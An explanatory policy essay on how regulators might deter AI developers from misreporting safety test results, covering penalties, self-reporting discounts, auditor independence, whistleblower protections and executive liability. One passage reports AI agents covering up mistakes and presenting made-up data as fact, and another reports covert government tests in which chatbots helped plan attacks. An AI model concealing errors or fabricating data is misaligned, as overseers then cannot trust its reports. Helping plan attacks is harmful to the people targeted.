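A developer that weighs the consequences will misreport if it expects to gain more than it loses. Its expected loss depends as much on the chance of discovery as on the size of the penalty. California's fine alone is too small to deter a large developer. The EU's could, but only if the Commission detects a sizable share of false reports and sets fines near the maximum.

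### From a correction to a prosecution

The best-known theory of how regulators should choose between mild and severe responses is responsive regulation. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, advise regulators to play tit for tat. A regulator starts with persuasion, punishes a company that does not cooperate, and becomes lenient again once the company does. They arrange the sanctions in a pyramid, with the mildest and most common at the base. Applied to AI developers, it might look like this, from the base upwards:

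| Response | Invented case where it might fit |
|---|---|
| Persuasion: an official asks for a correction | A system card gives an old model's refusal rate |
| Formal warning with a deadline | The developer corrects the rate in one document and leaves it in two others |
| Civil penalty | The developer ignores the warning, or keeps leaving out test runs through carelessness |
| Prosecution | Managers hide a valid run from a federal agency |
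| Suspension or withdrawal of the model | The model may be dangerous, and the regulator no longer trusts the developer's reports |

Ayres and Braithwaite expect a regulator with severe sanctions in reserve to need them less often, because companies will comply earlier. But Braithwaite (2014) argues in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* that in some contexts the theory fails if its most severe sanction is violent.

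Few authorities can impose the full range of penalties. The European Commission can fine a developer and withdraw its model but cannot prosecute anyone. Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can seek civil penalties at most, and UA.News reports in *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* that the state cannot shut a model down immediately.

The White House has used a measure like those at the top of the pyramid without a statute. In June 2026 it told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 publicly yet, and the government approved customers one by one during a preview. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) calls this the clearest sign yet of a licensing regime for frontier models, though without defined standards. The White House acted because of cyber risk, not a false report, but a developer that expects to need approval for its next model has a strong reason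 to keep the government's trust.

Ayres and Braithwaite also propose enforced self-regulation, a middle way between self-regulation and detailed government rules. A company writes its own rules, a public body ratifies them, and the state enforces them if the company doesn't. SB 53 follows this model, except that nobody has to approve a developer's safety framework before the developer is held to it.

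### When persuasion is the wrong start

The pyramid suits repeated, minor breaches. If a developer omits the number of attempts from ten system cards, a regulator can ask for it the first time, issue a warning the second time and impose a fine the third. The delay does little harm, and the regulator learns whether the company is careless or defiant.

Starting with mild penalties and escalating after repeated breaches works much less well when a single breach could be catastrophic. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, point out that a regulator controlling potentially catastrophic risks may have to start with severe sanctions. If a developer has hidden a result showing that its model can help someone make a biological weapon, waiting for a second breach may be too late. The regulator would need to restrict the model before working out why the result was missing.

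Baldwin and Black also argue that a regulator may find it hard to return to persuasion after punishing a company, because punishment damages the relationship that persuasion depends on. They add that a company may respond less to its regulator than to its competitors or the culture of its industry. A developer racing a rival to release a model might ignore a warning that a less hurried company would take seriously. If the regulator knows this, it wastes time by starting with persuasion.

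There is some evidence that the approach works, although its supporters collected much of it. Braithwaite's web page *Responsive Regulation* lists studies he considers favourable, including one on companies' compliance with disclosure rules. None of the listed titles is about AI.

A regulator could combine the two approaches by basing its first response on the possible harm. It could ask a developer to correct a wrong figure about coding ability, but demand the logs the same day if the wrong figure were about weapons.

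### Does the penalty exceed the gain?

Economists usually model a company's decision to comply as a gamble, as Heyes explains in a review of enforcement research. In the simplest version, misreporting does not pay if

p × F > G

where p is the probability that an authority discovers and proves the misreporting, F is the penalty, and G is the gain.

Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $40 billion. California's maximum penalty for one violation, $1 million, equals about 13 minutes of that revenue. The EU's maximum, 3% of annual revenue, is $1.2 billion, or about 11 days' worth. Suppose also that one bad test result would delay a release by a month and cost the developer $150 million in profit. The developer would then gain $150 million by hiding the result.

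| Probability of discovery and proof | Expected penalty in California | Expected penalty in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 | $60 million |
| 12.5% | $125,000 | $150 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $600 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $1.2 billion |

California's fine is far below the $150 million the developer would gain by misreporting, even if the state catches every false report. The EU's maximum fine of $1.2 billion would deter the developer if the chance of discovery were above 12.5%. But the Commission has to keep its fines proportionate. If it usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, $120 million, the fine would not deter this developer even if discovery were certain.

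This calculation leaves out a lot. A court might count several violations, although 12 of them would raise California's maximum penalty to only $12 million. A court might also make the developer give up its profit, as California is asking in its lawsuit against OpenAI. The developer would then lose $151 million if caught, but most of that would be money it gained by misreporting, so the probability of being caught would still have to exceed 99% to deter it.

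Lost business can deter misreporting far more than a fine. If a public finding would lead customers and government departments to cancel contracts worth $600 million in profit, a developer that also pays a $1 million fine loses $601 million, and a probability of being caught of about 25% is enough to deter it. Almost all of the deterrence then comes from the finding rather than the fine. Losing its permits probably hurt Cruise, too, more than the money it paid. However, the effect depends on customers having another developer to switch to, and they may not leave if every large developer has had a similar scandal.

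The probability can also change after the developer decides. Ayres and Braithwaite report that US enforcement actions under the Clean Water Act had fallen to 27% of their 1977 peak by 1982, but were 30% above that peak by 1984. A developer that hides a result under a lenient regulator may face a stricter one before the time limit for a penalty runs out.

Finally, the calculation treats the company as one person, but the executive who approves a system card doesn't pay the company's fine. This is the main argument for making executives personally liable.

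### A discount for owning up

A regulator can give companies a lower penalty for reporting their own violations without making violations more attractive. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows this in a mathematical model in which the authority catches only some offenders.

If the developer above has a 10% chance of being discovered and stays silent, its expected penalty is 10% of $1.2 billion, or $120 million. If the regulator lowers the penalty to $119 million for companies that report themselves, a developer that has broken the rule will report, because that is slightly cheaper than taking the risk. A developer still deciding whether to break the rule expects to pay almost as much as it would without the discount, so the discount hardly weakens deterrence.

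Kaplow and Shavell identify two benefits of self-reporting. The authority saves money because it does not have to detect the companies that come forward, and those companies face a known penalty instead of an uncertain one, which benefits any that dislike risk. The authority still has to investigate companies that stay silent, because otherwise they would be less likely to be caught and would have less reason to report.

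If the penalty discount for self-reporting is too large, misreporting can still be profitable. If the regulator charged self-reporters only $10 million, a developer could gain $50 million by misreporting, confess and keep $40 million.

Fear of publicity can keep a developer from reporting its own violation. Suppose news of the violation would cost the developer $400 million in business. That loss is certain if the developer reports and the report becomes public, but only 10% likely if it stays silent. Silence then costs $160 million on average and reporting at least $400 million, so even waiving the entire fine would not persuade the developer to come forward. Confidential reporting removes this obstacle, and California exempts the incident reports it receives from its public records law, but customers and outside researchers learn less as a result.

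### Waiting to see who noticed

Kaplow and Shavell's result is weaker if, after the violation, a company learns more about its chances of being caught. In *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting*, Feess and Walzl model offenders who privately learn how likely they are to be caught before deciding whether to report. In one version of their model, the best penalty discount for reporting shrinks as these chances vary more between offenders.

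Suppose, for example, that the developer's chance of discovery averages 10%, but after the violation it learns that the chance is either 1% or 19%, each equally likely. At 1%, its expected fine is $12 million, so it stays silent. At 19%, its expected fine is $228 million, so it reports and pays the reduced $119 million. Because it can use the discount only when discovery is likely, before the violation it expects to pay an average of about $65 million, little more than half of the $120 million it would expect to pay without the discount.

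Developers faced a similar choice about disclosing the test incidents of 2026, and their decisions fit this pattern to different degrees. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face intrusion when the intrusion was already public and its role was likely to be discovered. Anthropic's case fits less clearly. The victims it had reached had noticed nothing, but it began its search only after OpenAI's announcement had put the whole industry under scrutiny.

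OpenAI's disclosures in mid-September come closest to true self-reporting. According to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, the company published six reports of misconduct by AI agents. Some of the agents had covered up mistakes or presented made-up data as fact. Outsiders would have had little chance of finding such behaviour. A regulator that wants more such reports should give them more credit than it gives an admission made after a victim complains.

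The theory also suggests that prosecutors were generous to Cruise, because the authorities had already spent some of the resources that self-reporting is supposed to save by the time the company offered to cooperate.

### Will punishment teach developers to say less?

Heavy penalties could discourage developers from looking for problems. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, offenders know what they have done, but Anthropic learned of its first incidents only by searching its old test records. If a law punishes a company for what such a search reveals but not for failing to search, the company is safer not searching. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring developers to review their logs at regular intervals and penalising those that don't.

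Critics of California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also fear that, because it covers informal statements, cautious lawyers may advise staff not to discuss the subject at all. The pressure to stay silent is greatest on people whose honest opinion differs from the prevailing one, because others are most likely to call their statements misleading.

Penalties for misreporting seem likely to make developers less candid outside their official documents, though nobody is known to have measured this. SB 53's publication duties limit this effect by preventing large developers from staying completely silent, and developers already had commercial reasons to say little about safety before the law existed. But no rule requires an engineer to give a frank interview, and the good-faith exception will reassure nervous companies only after courts have applied it a few times.

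However, developers could also use voluntary disclosure to protect themselves from scrutiny or punishment. A developer could win praise for openness by publishing several minor incidents while keeping quiet about a serious one. It could also confess to misreporting the day before a newspaper exposes it, then ask for leniency.

Regulators can limit this by giving a discount only to a company that reports before the victim or the authority has found the problem, hands over the complete logs and has not committed the same violation before. Short deadlines also help because they give a developer less time to find out whether anyone noticed. In November 2026 a panel advising California's governor proposed cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.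 First reports would then contain more mistakes, so the state would have to keep letting developers amend them without a penalty.

The two worries conflict less than they seem to, because regulators can be lenient about an early report that turns out to be wrong and still punish a late or selective one severely.

### Who would notice a false report?

How well these sums deter misreporting depends on the chance of discovery, and SB 53 does little to raise it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify that developers keep their commitments. Enforcement therefore relies on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. ARI expects the state to act only in fairly egregious cases.

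England's fishing quotas show what can happen when regulators rely on companies' own reports and can check very few of them. Baldwin and Black describe how boats landed fish at many sites around the coast and inspectors could see only a small proportion of landings. Fishers reported their own catches, and under-reporting was extensive. Nobody could determine how many violations went undetected, so the authorities could not tell whether their inspections were working.

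Regulators have far fewer companies to inspect in AI than in fishing, which makes their task easier, but an unreported test run leaves even less trace than an unreported catch.

Governments can run some tests without a developer's help. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), investigators from the US Government Accountability Office ran covert tests in spring 2026 and got usable help with planning attacks from four widely used chatbots, though they ran too few trials for statistical significance. Governments can use such tests to challenge a claim about safeguards on a public product, but not to learn the results of the developer's own tests before release.

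### California's auditor laws

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. Neither requires a developer to hire one.

According to Mondaq, from 1 January 2029 AB 1405 requires anyone in California who sells or conducts audits of AI companies' compliance with state law to register. An auditor may not check its own earlier work or have a financial interest that would impair its objectivity. It also may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, was responsible at the company for the subject of the audit. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so investigators could compare what an auditor saw with what the developer later published.

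An audit report must also describe whether the company followed its internal safety standards. This is probably the most useful requirement for detecting a false safety report, because it could reveal that the developer never ran a test it had promised.

SB 813 creates a voluntary second tier, in which the state will certify "independent verification organisations" that can show expertise in assessing AI risks. If someone sues a developer over harm caused by a model, an audit by one of these organisations will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives developers a reason to buy an audit but little reason to choose a strict auditor.

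On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to speed up the work. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) sets deadlines of 1 May 2027 for the certification criteria and 1 December 2027 for the registry. Newsom also asked for advice on whether the state should require independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file.

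On 18 November, Newsom presented a report published two days earlier. It recommends that California set baseline standards and require independent testing during a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed verifiers would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News, so a developer could no longer decide alone which results the state sees.

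These are recommendations and have no legal force. Newsom, who is about to leave office, said on 23 November that his administration had drafted a bill and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Lawmakers are not known to have passed it by early December.

California is considering compulsory checks, and Illinois already requires outside auditors. Hashim reports that Google called in June for audits of frontier models under government oversight.

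### Who pays the auditor?

An auditor that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to overlook problems. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies want to keep working with them.

Suppose, as a rough example, that an auditor finds a hidden test run. If it reports the run, it has a 50% chance of losing a contract with the developer worth $10 million in future profit, an expected loss of $5 million. If it stays quiet, there is a 10% chance that the state will find out and revoke a licence worth $20 million, an expected loss of $2 million. Staying quiet therefore costs the auditor $3 million less on average. If the state chose the auditor, as the governor's panel suggests it should consider, the developer could not take the contract away and the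 expected loss from reporting would disappear.

There is no known experiment on the incentives of AI auditors, but there is a good one on pollution auditors. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions. In a randomised trial published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues changed this system for about half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy.

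Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. The researchers made several changes at once, so the result does not show how much each one contributed.

The lesson applies to AI only if a second tester can repeat the first one's work. That is possible if the developer has kept the exact model version, prompts and settings, and the state can find someone competent to use them. Random rechecks would be much less informative for judgements about risk, because two honest auditors may disagree.

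### Evaluators inside the company

The executive order also asked about placing verifiers inside large developers' offices. A verifier there could see test runs as they happen, which would make it harder for the developer to hide a run later. Developers would also find it easier to share dangerous details with someone in the building than to send them outside.

But Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the conditions that help a regulator and an industry cooperate, such as familiarity, also make the regulator more likely to start serving the industry's interests (known as regulatory capture). They propose giving citizens' groups a role in enforcement. The Midas Project plays a similar part in California, but it has no right to see a developer's records.

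AI expertise is also scarce outside the companies. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector and that nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is privately owned. Outside auditors therefore often need a developer's data and computers to check its claims. Hashim adds that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of an American professor in comparable fields.

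Policy experts also take jobs at AI developers and in government. The Carnegie Endowment study of how California should verify companies' claims, by Ziosi and others, lists one contributor who has since joined Anthropic, an adviser who has joined OpenAI, and another contributor who now works for the state office that receives incident reports. These moves show how small the field is, though they are not evidence that the study was biased. AB 1405's 12-month rule covers only people who move from a developer to an auditor, so it does not address the conflict of interest of an auditor's employee who hopes for a job at the developer.

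### What whistleblowers can and cannot safely report

Often only an employee who saw an unreported run can tell the authorities about it. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the act or a substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

The final act's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A July 2025 version of the bill had covered contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments limited who qualifies and weakened the safeguards that critics had sought.

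If a safety report were false, the AI protections would cover the engineer who ran the tests, but not a contractor who graded the answers or an accountant who noticed that the testing team had used far more computing power than ten runs require. California's general labour law fills part of this gap by protecting any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected breach of the law. Contractors, and employees who report a danger that breaks no rule, still have less protection. CalMatters reports that the governor's panel recommended extending the AI protections to contractors and former employees.

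SB 53 doesn't offer whistleblowers a reward either. The SEC pays them 10–30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, so even a 30% reward would be only $300,000, a small sum for someone whose shares in the company may be worth millions. A reward would probably raise the chance of discovery more if the fines were larger.

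### Should executives face prosecution?

A company's fine falls mainly on its shareholders. Suppose an executive at the hypothetical developer will receive a $5 million bonus if a model is released on time, and owns 0.01% of the company, which is worth $800 billion. If the EU fines the company $1.2 billion and its value falls by the same amount, the executive's shares lose $120,000 in value. Even if the fine were certain, that loss would not outweigh the bonus. The strongest reason for holding executives criminally liable is that the threat of prison changes this calculation.

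One model is the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which requires chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify periodic financial reports. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the requirements faces up to ten years in prison, or up to 20 if the false certification is wilful. The duty also makes it harder for executives to claim that nobody told them about a problem, because they need to ask questions before signing.

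Opponents of a new offence can point out that existing law already covers the worst conduct, since an executive who knowingly lies to investors or a federal agency can go to prison. They can also argue that prosecutors often cannot prove what senior people knew, so a new offence might mostly catch junior staff whose names are on the documents. In the Boeing case, prosecutors charged a technical pilot rather than a senior executive, and a jury acquitted him.

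Another objection is that the threat of prison could make reports worse. An executive who could be jailed for a wrong statement may want fewer tests, vaguer conclusions and less written discussion of bad results. The opposition to SB 1047's perjury clause showed that people may fear such a law even if they would never be convicted under it. Standards for safety testing are also much less settled than those for accounting, so prosecutors and juries might mistake an honest but unusual scientific judgement for a lie.

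Liability is easiest to justify for facts that an executive can check before signing. A chief executive could certify that the company tested the version it released, that the report lists every run, and that nobody altered the logs. It would be an offence to certify any of these statements knowing it was false. The offence would apply to deliberate lies in public reports and state filings, which federal law may not cover, but not to executives who wrongly judged a risk to be low. Its deterrent effect would still depend on someone discovering the lie, for example by finding a run that the report left out.
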